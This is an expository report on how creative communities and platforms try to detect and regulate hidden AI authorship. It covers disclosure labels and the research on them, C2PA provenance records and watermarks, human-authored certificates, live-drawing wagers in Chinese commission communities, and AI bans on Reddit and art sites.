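Courts could impose larger sanctions than a forum can. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* concedes that the law has never required artists to reveal exactly how they made a work, and that audiences' preferences alone don't make such a requirement necessary. Its argument for disclosure also rests on the human connection between author and audience, which people can't sensibly look for in a work without knowing whether a person created it. The article argues that audiences should be able to choose, and does not call AI authorship immoral.

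One option is a law requiring disclosure. Another is for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to act against sellers who mislead buyers by not disclosing AI use. The article's more unusual proposal relies on copyright. American law gives no copyright in material that AI created, so a company that claims an entire work as human-made may be claiming something that belongs to the public. A court can then refuse to enforce the company's rights, even in the parts that people made, under a doctrine called copyright misuse.

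A publisher might sue over copies of a comic and claim that people drew it, when AI generated the pictures and a person wrote the story. If the court found misuse, the publisher could also lose the ability to protect the story. That loss would be a very large S in the calculation above, and it would fall on the companies that earn the most from hidden AI work.

However, the proposal would do little for most creative communities. Copyright misuse matters only when somebody tries to enforce a copyright, which a person who posts AI stories for comments is unlikely to do. The Federal Trade Commission is also unlikely to investigate the sale of a $40 drawing. Sanctions of any kind do little to deter people if they have almost no chance of being caught.

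### What a missing label tells people

Labelling some works as AI-made can lead people to assume that unlabelled works are human-made, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Suppose that 10 of the 100 works in a gallery are AI-made and only 6 of those are labelled. Viewers who assume that the 94 unlabelled works are all human-made will be wrong about 4 of them.

Some of this extra trust is justified. Before the labels, 10% of the works that viewers had to wonder about were AI-made, and now only about 4% are. With an audience that values human works at 100 and AI works at 20, the labels change what everyone earns:

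| AI works labelled | AI share of unlabelled works | Offer for an unlabelled work | What an AI user loses by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10% | 92 | 72 |
| 6 of 10 | 4.3% | 96.6 | 76.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 100 | 80 |

As more creators disclose their AI use, audiences have more reason to trust unlabeled work. That helps honest artists, but it also helps people who hide their AI use, which makes hiding it more tempting. A disclosure rule that works well at first could therefore get harder to maintain.

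Even so, partial compliance can help a lot. If a disclosure rule persuaded two of the five hidden AI users in the thin-margin community to label their work, about 64 of the human creators would stay instead of none. This assumes that the audience knows how many hidden works remain, and that the labelled works don't take much attention from human ones.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect of AI labels with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, and judged whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were real photographs, and AI had made or altered the other six. One group saw no labels, while two others saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a picture's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Labels on some pictures raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by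 about 0.02.

The extra trust was small and, on average, justified, since six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real in the groups that saw labels, compared with six of twelve in the group that didn't. Trust also seemed to increase more for real photographs than for unlabelled AI pictures, but the study was too small to be sure. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, likewise found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

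People can also read too much into a missing label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), 1,354 people in Europe and the United States judged whether the claims in 24 news-style posts were true. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third group saw posts of which a third were wrongly labeled or wrongly left unlabeled.

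The labels helped participants reject false claims that came with AI images. But participants who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. They treated a label about how an image was made as a guide to whether the post was true. A client might make a similar mistake by assuming that an artist drew an unlabelled picture from scratch when the artist had traced someone else's.

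Participants relied on the labels without fully trusting them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% still thought they had noticed AI images that lacked one. The question itself may have prompted this answer, but the result also suggests that people would keep looking for hidden AI work even under a perfect labelling system. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held beforehand, participants considered labels that depend on the uploader's honesty the least reliable.

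Both experiments dealt with news and public events, so neither shows how much a missing label matters to someone choosing a novel or commissioning a portrait.

### The trouble with a single label

An "AI-generated" label doesn't distinguish an artist who used AI to remove a stray line from one who typed a prompt and posted the result, and audiences often assume the second. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had done all the work.

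Some creators don't disclose small uses of AI because they fear how viewers will react. LeeYouk interviewed one who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a page. This person thought the changes were too small to disclose and feared that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-made. Another interviewee described the backlash against an animator who had used AI to adjust colours. These are only two people, but the Steam disclosure for a remake of *Tomb Raider* caused a similar argument. The studio said that everything in the finished game would be "human-crafted", and *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that, if so, Valve's rules did not seem to require a disclosure. Developers who see such a reaction may decide to disclose only what the rules require.

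A crude label may also change how people work. In the experiments reported in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people made pictures with an AI image generator, and some expected a label to disclose the AI's part. Most of those who expected a label left the creative work to the AI because they feared that the audience wouldn't recognise their own contribution. A rule meant to protect human creativity could therefore lead people to put less of their own creativity into works made with AI. The participants were already using AI, though, so the experiments don't show whether a label would persuade someone to draw by hand instead.

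More detailed disclosures would be fairer than a checkbox. An illustrator could write, for example, that she used AI for three pose ideas and then drew the picture herself. LeeYouk built a trial system in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. Creators thought it helped them explain their decisions, but viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the picture more.

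Research on news points to the same tension. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, about two thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted to be able to look up more. LeeYouk also describes research in which detailed disclosures made readers check sources more but lowered their trust and interest in subscribing. An art site could show a short label with the details one click away, so that a careful viewer could at least check whether AI helped with the colours or made the whole picture.

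### Where disclosure is worth asking for

Disclosure works best where creators lose little by being honest. A gallery that gives labelled AI pictures their own section, with an audience that enjoys them, gives creators who use AI a place to show their work. A site that hides labelled works from its search results gives these creators a strong reason to leave the label off. A community that mainly wants to know which works use AI should therefore avoid punishing creators who disclose it.

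A critique group is small enough for disclosure to work. A member could say that AI drafted the second scene and that she wants comments only on the plot. The others can then decide how much time to spend on it, and they won't waste time correcting AI-written dialogue. If they would rather not read AI text at all, she learns that before anyone feels cheated.

Clients who commission art can ask a precise question before they pay, such as whether AI will produce any part of the finished picture. A written answer settles in advance what counts as AI use, so the artist can't later claim to have misunderstood. It also gives the client a clear reason to demand a refund if the answer was false, though it doesn't make a false answer easier to detect.

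In large anonymous markets, self-reported labels are unlikely to achieve much unless the platform also checks works, as Deezer does. If Amazon published the declarations it already collects from authors, readers who want human-written books could avoid some of the AI ones. But authors who now answer truthfully in private would have a new reason to lie.

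## Can a work's origin be proved?

A disclosure rule depends on people telling the truth about their own work. Communities that want stronger assurance have tried technical marks inside the file, certificates from an organisation, and evidence of the artist at work.

It is much easier to prove that AI made a picture than to prove that it didn't. One reliable mark from an image generator can prove that it did, but someone trying to prove that it didn't would have to account for everything that happened between the blank page and the finished picture.

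### Signed edit histories

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a free standard for recording a file's history in records called Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that creates them, Adobe builds them into its Creative Cloud software, and image generators attach them to their output.

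Suppose an illustrator draws a fox in a program that supports the standard. The record then works like this:

1. The program notes what she does, such as creating the file, cropping it or using an AI tool to fill in the background.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the notes and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
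4. It stores the signed record inside the file, and sometimes online as well.
5. When someone opens the picture in software that reads these records, that software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

If she later pastes the fox into a larger picture, the new record includes the fox's record, so a file's history can branch like a family tree.

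When the checks succeed, a viewer knows that the record belongs to the picture and that nobody has tampered with it since signing. C2PA itself stresses that this does not show the record is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that some of the standard's promoters have overstated what it does. By the paper's account, the standard guarantees only that checking software can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file, not that two checking programs will agree.

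The maker of the software or camera issues the signature, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. An artist can add proof of her own identity but doesn't have to. The record therefore covers only what happened inside the drawing program. Someone could generate a picture of a fox with AI elsewhere and copy it by hand, and the program would record real brush strokes.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that a record with a valid signature can falsely claim human authorship, even if AI generated every pixel. An attacker can also remove a record and sign a different one in its place.

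Microsoft helped found C2PA, but its own researchers are cautious about the standard. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that an offline camera can't produce highly reliable records of origin without protected hardware for the purpose. An artist's home computer is probably at least as easy to tamper with. They also note that the standard works for text only in formats that can hold these records, such as PDF and Office files. A writer can't attach one to a chapter pasted into a forum's comment box.

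### Watermarks

Many AI generators also put an invisible watermark in their output. They make tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice, and a decoder can find the pattern later, even after some editing. Google's version, SynthID, is no longer limited to Google's products. *Drowning in AI Slop* also found it in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway in September 2026.

A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, sometimes just a tracking number, but it is harder to lose. If someone strips the signed record out of a file, a viewer can use the watermark's number to find a full copy stored online. Young and colleagues think combining the two is the most promising route to reliable results. A moderator also has a concrete reason to investigate if a picture's signed history contains no AI step but its pixels hold an AI watermark.

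A watermark that decodes properly is good evidence that a particular company's AI contributed to a file. It doesn't show how much, so it has the same weakness as a single "AI-generated" label. A community that objects only to work made largely by AI would still have to ask what the tool did.

People can also misuse watermarks against honest artists. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make real work look synthetic or synthetic work look real. A rival might run an artist's hand-drawn picture through an AI editor that adds a watermark, then circulate the marked copy as proof of cheating. The artist would need an earlier, unmarked copy to answer the charge.

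A missing watermark is very little proof that a person made the work. Some AI tools don't add one. *Drowning in AI Slop* tested files from the generator Luma and found only a visible logo, which anyone could crop out. Someone hiding their use of AI can choose such a tool or alter a picture until the decoder fails to detect its watermark. Text is even harder to watermark reliably, because every known method is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works less well on short passages.

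More AI files should carry marks that identify them as AI-generated, since European law now requires generators to add them. But people who want to pass AI pictures off as human work have a reason to remove the marks, so the unmarked pictures will include most of the ones a community is worried about.

### Do platforms keep these records?

Most people learn that a work carries a signed record or watermark only if the platform detects it and chooses to show them a label.

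In *Drowning in AI Slop*, the audit mentioned earlier, platforms labelled 61% of test uploads. On 21 September 2026, its researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, so the researchers ended up with 17 files. Fifteen carried marks that software could read. The researchers posted the files from new accounts on four platforms and checked for labels a day later. The table also includes an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which used only tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

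| Platform | Uploads labelled in September 2026 | Share | Share in Indicator's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | About half |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | Not tested |

Labelling seems to have improved, though the two tests used different files. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, even though each carried several kinds of mark, and YouTube missed the OpenAI video.

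The researchers then downloaded their own posts where the platform let them. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read. This fits the claim that watermarks survive better than signed records. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to files it had labelled. Anyone who saved a picture from another platform and reposted it elsewhere would often pass on less evidence than the first uploader had supplied.

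Test uploads are also an easy case, because nobody tried to hide anything. Among ordinary posts, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that TikTok had left 58% of AI content unlabelled in one sample and 41% in another. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, experts inspected 500 posts from the four platforms in 2026. Of the posts they judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, 42% had neither a platform label nor a visible notice. The studies searched for different topics, so their figures can't show a trend. The experts counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing ones. LeeYouk concludes that a missing label doesn't show that a picture is free of AI.

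These tests used AI files, but the same losses affect honest artists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip out Content Credentials. If an illustrator keeps a signed history of her fox picture, the copy she posts may lose it. She can still show the original file to a client who asks, but a stranger browsing a gallery sees only a picture without credentials, which an impostor could also post.

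If signed histories became common, artists without them might start to look suspicious. In C2PA's explainer, the answer to "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" begins "Maybe." C2PA adds that it doesn't want a two-tier system in which people generally trust such work less. But it can't control what viewers infer, and an artist who works in old software or on paper could be at a disadvantage.

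### Certificates for human-made work

Writers' organisations have taken the simpler approach of asking authors to promise that people wrote their work. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" certificate for members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone whose book is published in the United States. An author registers the title, signs a legal agreement that people wrote the text, and receives a registration number and a logo for the cover. Registration is free for members, while non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity to an outside company. The Guild says authors can normally register ten titles a year, and it lists certified books in a public database.

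The Authors Guild doesn't check manuscripts when it certifies books as human authored. Its *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild knows of no truly reliable way to test a text for AI, so it relies on the author's agreement and on reports of misuse. It does check who the author is, which makes it harder for an anonymous operation to certify hundreds of books. Readers can use the certification database to verify only that a named person promised to have written the book, although the Guild's *Human Authored Certification* says they can use it to "verify a book's human origins".

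The promise is unclear enough that two honest authors could read the Guild's documents and disagree about whether the same novel qualifies. An author may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite whole sentences. The Guild's March announcement also allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining, but the FAQ accepts these uses only at a very high level. It treats AI-developed characters and plots as outside the spirit of the scheme, even if no AI text survives in the book.

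The fee cannot separate honest authors from dishonest ones in the way Spence's model requires, because both pay the same $10. If the certificate works as a costly signal, it does so through the threat of punishment. The Guild can sue for misuse of its trademark and for breach of the agreement. The agreement increases the penalty for lying but not the chance of getting caught. If the logo earns a dishonest author an extra $500 and getting caught would cost $20,000, lying still pays when that chance is below about 2.5%.

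The Guild replies, fairly, that publishing has always relied on promises, since authors guarantee in their contracts that their work is original and publishers rarely check. But Hachette's disclosure rule and O'Keefe's ban on AI relied on the same kind of promise, and neither settled what had happened in the disputes over *Shy Girl* and *Wild Horse Country*.

Few books carry a certificate so far:

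| Scheme | Launch | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild (United States) | January 2025 | More than 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles by March 2026 |
| Society of Authors (United Kingdom) | March 2026 | More than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September 2026 |
| Writers' Union of Canada | November 2026 | Close to 100 authors on the morning after launch |

The American figures come from Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) and the British ones from Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*. For comparison, eight Amazon subcategories alone gained 479,000 books between 2008 and 2025. A reader therefore learns almost nothing when a book has no certificate.

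In *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, the writers' victim-support blog Writer Beware calls schemes of this kind "deceptive by their very nature", because readers will assume that somebody has checked. It also doubts that many readers care.

An organiser of the Canadian scheme responds to the demand for proof in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, published in the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room (2026). He describes the label as a promise from the author to the reader. He has years of drafts to back up his own certificate but doesn't want to join a contest to prove he is human. Relying on a promise makes sense for readers who already know and trust an author. But the lemons problem mainly concerns strangers, and an unknown author's promise gives them little more assurance than no promise at all.

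Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* counts at least eight attempts to create a globally recognized label for human-made work. Some let people download a badge with little or no checking, while others charge for an audit by analysts and detection software. Verify My Writing, a service described by Writer Beware, runs a manuscript through the AI detector Pangram for up to $90 and offers a seal to books that score at least 95. Readers then don't have to rely on the author's word, but the seal can be no more reliable than Pangram's detection.

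The most interesting attempt was a service called Authortegrity. Its founder wanted to combine a detector with identity checks, early drafts, vouching by other people and the author's publications from before 2022. He designed the process to be too much trouble for someone mass-producing AI books but easy enough for a real author, which closely matches Spence's condition. Under the service's planned rules, a book would count as human-authored even if a person had written only half of it. By January 2026 the service was on hold until further notice.

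### Drafts, layer files and process videos

To prove human origin, a certificate would need an audit of the creative process, as Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* points out, and the burden would fall on creators. Many already take on some of that burden by keeping sketches, saving files with each layer of paint separate, or recording a time-lapse video of the whole drawing.

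Such evidence used to be convincing because an impostor would have had to work backwards from a finished picture, inventing a rough sketch, then a cleaner one, then the colours, with believable mistakes along the way. That could take as much skill as drawing the picture honestly.

In the Chinese commission community that Shen and colleagues studied, suspected artists used to defend themselves by sharing layer files, posting process videos, or answering accusations point by point with annotated pictures. Interviewees thought this evidence had gradually lost its value as it became easier to fake. One said that people now watch artists draw live because AI can fake a recorded drawing process too. In Spence's terms, the evidence became a weaker signal because AI reduced the effort of faking it, much as it had reduced the effort of making the picture.

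Viewers had also learned what to look for. One suspected artist's video began with clean line work and no rough draft, and another's showed almost no corrections at the drafting stage. Both videos made accusers more suspicious. But some artists may draw confidently or start recording late, so an honest video can fail to convince viewers.

The platforms where clients commission drawings did not settle doubts about a work's origin. One interviewee said the platforms usually looked at a finished picture and a few stages of its making. She recalled a prominent artist whom people accused of using AI after the site Mihuashi had included them in a featured ranking. Another interviewee said that with no official way to settle such doubts, "the entire trust chain from artist to commissioner simply snapped".

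### The AI duidu

The community's answer was the AI duidu, a wager in which an artist accused of using AI draws live before voters. At first, people who doubted an artist would ask her to draw on a livestream, with no money involved. Later, people added stakes to make it harder for accused artists to run off and to give honest ones some compensation. Neither side trusted the other with the money, so they needed an intermediary to hold it.

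Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people. Eleven had been accusers, five had been intermediaries and three had been accused, with some in more than one role, so the study's account probably leans towards the accusers. All 17 were women aged 18 to 32. The researchers found them through posts about duidus on the social media site Xiaohongshu.

The procedure has four stages.

A challenge starts when someone notices a suspicious picture, often in a feed or on a commission site, and the argument becomes public. Either side can propose a duidu. Accused artists proposed one surprisingly often, sometimes by telling a critic to stop complaining and sign a bet. A rude or defiant reply from the artist could also turn a vague doubt into a formal challenge.

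The artist and the accuser choose an intermediary and agree on the rules of the bet. Each commonly stakes two to three times the artist's commission price, though some settle for a public apology instead. An artist might propose a high stake to frighten off challengers, and an accuser might propose a low one so the artist will accept. Both are under pressure to bet, because refusing makes the artist look guilty and the accuser look like a slanderer.

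In a **livestream**, the artist draws something new while viewers watch. In seven cases the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only once the stream had begun, "leaving no time at all to use AI", as one intermediary put it. Most assignments resembled the disputed picture so viewers could compare the two. Sometimes the artist only shared her screen, but stricter versions added a camera pointed at her hands and desk. Some early streams ran overnight, and later ones normally lasted about two hours. Audiences ranged from three or four people to several thousand.

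Voters usually have to be certified artists or show payment records for commissions. They compare the artist's technique in the two pictures, including how she builds up a face, chooses colours and makes mistakes. They then vote on whether she used AI in the original. The intermediary announces the result and hands over the money.

In one case, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that the artist had used AI. In another, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 voters (88%) did. These majorities are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because voters had often watched the same stream and read the same comments, so they were not judging independently. In the first case, the accuser had posted the survey. In some duidus, accusers or intermediaries deleted hints from the chat or muted people who disagreed. Nobody knows how often the voters are right, because no one has tested them with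 pictures of known origin.

Many duidus never reach a vote. The interviewees' main cases break down as follows, although some of them may have described the same dispute:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accuser won | 10 |
| Cancelled | 8 |
| Still in progress | 2 |
| Artist cleared | 0 |

One accuser thought that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names through a duidu. The number may be low because the accusers were usually right. But the study includes nobody who went through a duidu and won, so it can't show whether the procedure protects honest artists.

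Some cases collapsed before the two sides had agreed on terms. In others, nobody deposited the stake, or somebody disappeared before the stream. One accused artist withdrew after her accuser looked into having the agreement notarised. Losers sometimes refused to pay after the vote, and one intermediary ran off with the money. Artists withdrew most often, and people tended to treat this as a confession, though one accuser pointed out that many artists are socially anxious.

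### What drawing live can show

A duidu can be evidence of skill because someone who can draw well need only give up an evening, while someone who can't will struggle however much time he has. Interviewees thought the weakest impostors were easy to spot, and one believed ten minutes of sketching was enough to expose them in obvious cases.

The community wants to know whether the artist used AI for a particular existing picture, which a live drawing test can't establish. A skilled artist who used AI to save ten hours of work can draw live as easily as an honest artist of the same ability, so both can pass. One interviewee recalled a famous case in which the artist clearly could have drawn the disputed picture and had older work that matched it. Many people still believed that AI had retouched the picture, and the livestream could not settle the matter.

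Honest artists can also fail. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day at work while viewers mocked her. She was only partly satisfied with the result, and she lost. We can't tell from the study whether she had used AI, but an honest artist might well draw badly in those conditions.

An invented example shows how much these two problems matter. Suppose that 100 accused artists draw live and that half of them did use AI:

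| Accused artists | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who used AI | 20, because they can draw well | 30 |
| 50 who did not | 40 | 10, because of nerves or slow working habits |

Three quarters of the artists who fail the test used AI, so failing is fairly good evidence of AI use. But a third of those who pass also used it. And the ten honest artists who fail are worse off than before, because the community now thinks it has proof against them.

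Artists can also cheat in cruder ways, such as hiring a stand-in or keeping a reference picture outside the camera's view. In one case, the person negotiating through an account turned out to be speaking for a different artist, who lived near an art academy. Interviewees also described dishonest intermediaries who took bribes or a percentage of the stake.

Most interviewees still thought the practice was worth having, mainly as a deterrent that makes undisclosed AI use riskier. One called it "a filter". This is plausible for artists who can't draw, since they have good reason to fear a challenge, but the practice gives skilled artists much less reason to avoid AI.

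### What proof costs an honest artist

An honest artist who accepts a duidu spends at least an evening on it, and usually longer because of arguments about the rules. She also stakes the price of several commissions. If she stakes three times her usual price and believes there is a 20% chance that voters will wrongly find against her, she expects to lose 0.6 of a commission, minus her expected winnings from the accuser. The damage to her reputation from a wrong verdict would probably hurt her far more than losing the stake.

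The artist also gives up some privacy, since strangers may watch her hands, her desk and part of her home. One accused artist refused to show her hands and surroundings because she found the demand degrading. In another case, the rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes and allowed only snacks on the desk.

The format also rewards people who draw steadily and without stopping. One accuser noticed that artists avoided ordinary corrections in case a revised line looked suspicious. Artists who work slowly, take long breaks or redo a pose repeatedly have to imitate somebody else's way of working. Even artists who haven't been accused feel the pressure described earlier to keep their style consistent.

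Newcomers are at a further disadvantage because they don't know the customs. One accused artist agreed to a duidu believing she only had to finish a drawing on camera, and learned after losing that this had never been the rule. The harassment can also continue after the dispute ends, as it did for the student who went to the police. Another interviewee worried about this because many community members are minors.

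An illustrator who spends 15 minutes per picture saving, labelling and storing evidence that she drew it loses 25 hours over 100 pictures. Clients may never ask to see the evidence, but she has to keep it in case they do, only because other people have hidden their use of AI.

### Comparing the evidence

No method does well on everything:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost to an honest creator | How to fake or evade it |
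|---|---|---|---|
| Signed edit history | What a particular program or camera recorded | Low with suitable software | Copy AI work by hand, or sign a false record |
| AI watermark | That a particular generator had some part in the file | None, unless someone marks a copy maliciously | Use a tool that adds no mark, or damage the mark |
| Certificate based on a promise | That a named person has made the promise | $10 or less per book in the American scheme | Lie |
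| Drafts, layer files and recordings | A believable route to the finished work | Some time on every piece | Produce them afterwards with AI |
| Live drawing | That the artist has the necessary skill now | Several hours, stress, privacy and a stake | Have the skill already, or hire a stand-in |

Most evidence that is easy to provide is also easy to fake or lose. Live drawing is harder to fake, but it shows an artist's skill rather than who made the disputed work. Artists also usually do it only after an accusation has harmed them.

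Clients could avoid part of this problem by asking for evidence while the artist is still working. On a video call, a client might ask an illustrator to open the half-finished file, turn the character's head a little and explain why the coat is red. This checks the commissioned picture itself and takes the artist a few minutes, and many clients already discuss sketches with their artists. Someone who can't draw would have to improvise. A skilled artist could still use AI after the call, but she would have to keep the result consistent with what the client had seen.

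This works better for a commission than for a marketplace, where thousands of strangers buy the same file and none of them saw the artist make it. It is also harder to do for novels, which people write alone over months or years. Even eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country* did not settle the matter for O'Keefe.

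## Do bans on AI work restore trust?

Many creative communities have banned AI work, but no study has measured whether their members trust each other more afterwards. The evidence suggests that a ban discourages some AI posts and may encourage human creators for a while. However, a community can't be sure its members are obeying a ban, since nobody can reliably prove that a person made a work.

Someone who says a ban "worked" may mean that there is less AI work, more human activity, fewer accusations or more trust. Any of these can happen without the others. If moderators delete every comment that mentions AI, accusations fall, but members stay as suspicious as before. If a ban drives away only the people who labelled their AI pictures, there is less AI work, but members still can't tell whether the unlabelled pictures were made with AI. Artists may post more because they like the policy,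 even if their audience is no more trusting.

### Who has banned AI work, and why

The largest count comes from Reddit, where each forum writes its own rules. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected data on 307,543 English-language subreddits, about a third of which had published rules. Because there was too much text to read by hand, they used an OpenAI language model to classify whether each set of rules covered AI. They compared its labels with their own on small samples and added the cases it got wrong to its instructions, such as rules against bots, which aren't necessarily rules against AI. After three rounds, the model's agreement with the human readers was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

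Among the 227,737 subreddits observed in both July 2023 and November 2024, the number with an AI rule rose 108%, from 1,348 to 2,808, while the number with any rules at all rose 8%. AI rules were still rare in November 2024, at 1.2% of subreddits, but among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule had risen from 8.4% to 17.1%.

Art forums made up 13% of the subreddits with AI rules, but only 2% of those with rules but none about AI. Celebrity forums were even more common, at 18% compared with 4%. Their members mostly share photographs and want to keep out doctored ones, so many of these AI rules have little to do with who made a creative work.

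Forums for emotional support were less likely than others to have an AI rule. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities tend to write rules after their members disagree, so a forum without a rule may never have argued about AI. A critique group might have no ban because none of its members would think of submitting a chatbot's story.

About 55% of the individual AI rules were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% were disclosure rules, though some rules fell into more than one group. One salsa forum allows AI recipes as long as the poster makes the salsa and shares a real photograph of it.

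The reasons that communities gave were mostly about quality:

| Reason given | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 13% |
| Inauthentic | 12% |
| Low effort | 11% |
| Not original | 7% |
| Ethics | 3% |
| Not human | 1% |

The researchers looked for eleven reasons, and at least 42% of the rules gave none of them. "Inauthentic" is less relevant here than it sounds, because it often refers to fake celebrity photographs. Few rules say outright that members want work by a person, but one music forum bans AI content because "We believe Hip hop is human made". That ban would still make sense if AI music became excellent, whereas a ban justified by low quality would be harder to defend.

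### What art platforms forbid

Some whole platforms have bans too. *Platform AI Policies*, an appendix to a study of two Chinese art sites, compares their rules:

| Platform | Rule on AI work |
|---|---|
| Fur Affinity | Bans anything made with an AI generator, including work derived from it |
| Graffiti Kingdom | Bans AI images; repeat offenders can lose the right to upload |
| Cara | Bans AI media from portfolios; allows labelled examples in news and discussion |
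| Newgrounds (art section) | Bans AI art, but allows minor uses that the artist discloses |
| INPRNT | Bans work that AI generated completely |
| Cubebrush | Allows labelled AI products, but hides them from searches and shopfronts |

Suppose an illustrator paints a knight by hand and puts an AI-generated forest behind him. Newgrounds would probably accept the picture if she disclosed the forest, since its rules give a similar example. INPRNT's rule doesn't seem to exclude it, because AI made only part of the picture. Posting it on Fur Affinity would break that site's rules. A reputation for cheating on one site could therefore follow her to another where she had broken no rules.

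Cubebrush, a marketplace for digital art materials such as 3D models, has a labelling rule that works almost like a ban. Thacker (2025), in *Cubebrush bans AI content from its online marketplace*, reports that sellers must now identify AI products, which then become "essentially invisible" to shoppers. The company says it ultimately wants a marketplace free of AI. Before the rule, its staff hid AI products by hand but missed some, according to 80 Level's *Cubebrush Marketplace Prohibits AI-Generated Content*. Because labelled products are now hidden from shoppers, sellers have a strong motive not to disclose AI use.

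A platform may also reconsider its ban. In early 2026, the 3D marketplace RenderHub told members in a *Feedback Request* that it had always taken a firm stance against AI but had to adjust because the technology was advancing so quickly. It proposed a policy based on honesty and transparency, with controls that let users choose what they see.

### ArtStation's alternative to a ban

ArtStation, where many professional artists keep their portfolios, has tried to support human artists without banning AI art. In 2022, protesting users filled much of the site's homepage with a crossed-out "AI" logo. Epic Games, which then owned the site, replied that its guidelines did not prohibit AI tools, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. ArtStation also offered a tag that artists could use to tell AI companies not to use their work, but each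 artist had to add it (*NoAI Tagging on Projects*, 2022).

KitBash acquired ArtStation in August 2026 (Epic Games, *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab*, 2026). A month later, it applied the NoAI tag to all old and new work unless the artist chose otherwise. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that ArtStation is also working with the internet company Cloudflare to block programs that collect pictures for AI training. ArtStation admitted that its "CreatedWithAI" label and filters had not stopped AI pictures from crowding out human work. It promised better ways to find professional art but did not explain how these would work or when they would arrive.

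ArtStation says it avoids a simple rule because artists use AI in many different ways. Creative Bloq quotes one artist who thought a ban would solve the problem with less work for the site and asked why ArtStation wouldn't introduce one. ArtStation replied but did not answer the question.

The artist may be underestimating the work involved. To enforce a ban, ArtStation would have to decide which pictures AI made. Ranking human work higher would require the same, unless the site relied on uploaders to label AI pictures honestly. But an artist whose picture is wrongly ranked lower loses only some views, while one who is wrongly banned may lose her portfolio and her reputation. The music service Deezer takes an approach similar to ranking by keeping the AI tracks it detects out of recommendations.

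ArtStation's measures so far mainly address AI training and competition for attention. They should help human artists whose work was hard to find, but they do much less for an employer who has found a portfolio and wants to know whether the applicant painted it.

### How moderators enforce a rule they can't fully check

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer moderators who together ran more than 100 subreddits. The researchers chose communities that restricted AI, so the interviews can't show what moderators in general think. The interviews also took place in summer 2023, when AI text was easier to recognise than it is now.

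These moderators emphasised people more than the published rules do. Ten of the 15 worried about how AI affects relationships in their communities, for example by leaving members with fewer real connections. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories from a suggested idea, said the forum existed so that writers could practise. Pasting the idea into ChatGPT gives a writer no practice, even if the resulting story is good.

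To find AI posts, twelve moderators looked for telltale words or patterns and six checked the poster's account and history. Six ran posts through detection software, though one had found that a detector flagged every poem. Most moderators were confident in their own judgement, which worried Lloyd and colleagues because evidence shows that such judgements are often wrong and can be biased.

Enforcement is also slow. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where volunteers answer history questions in depth, pointed out that a person can generate a long answer almost instantly, while a moderator has to read all of it. Another moderator said they might watch a suspected member for a while to avoid banning an honest one. This is sensible, but any AI posts stay up in the meantime, and other members keep reading them.

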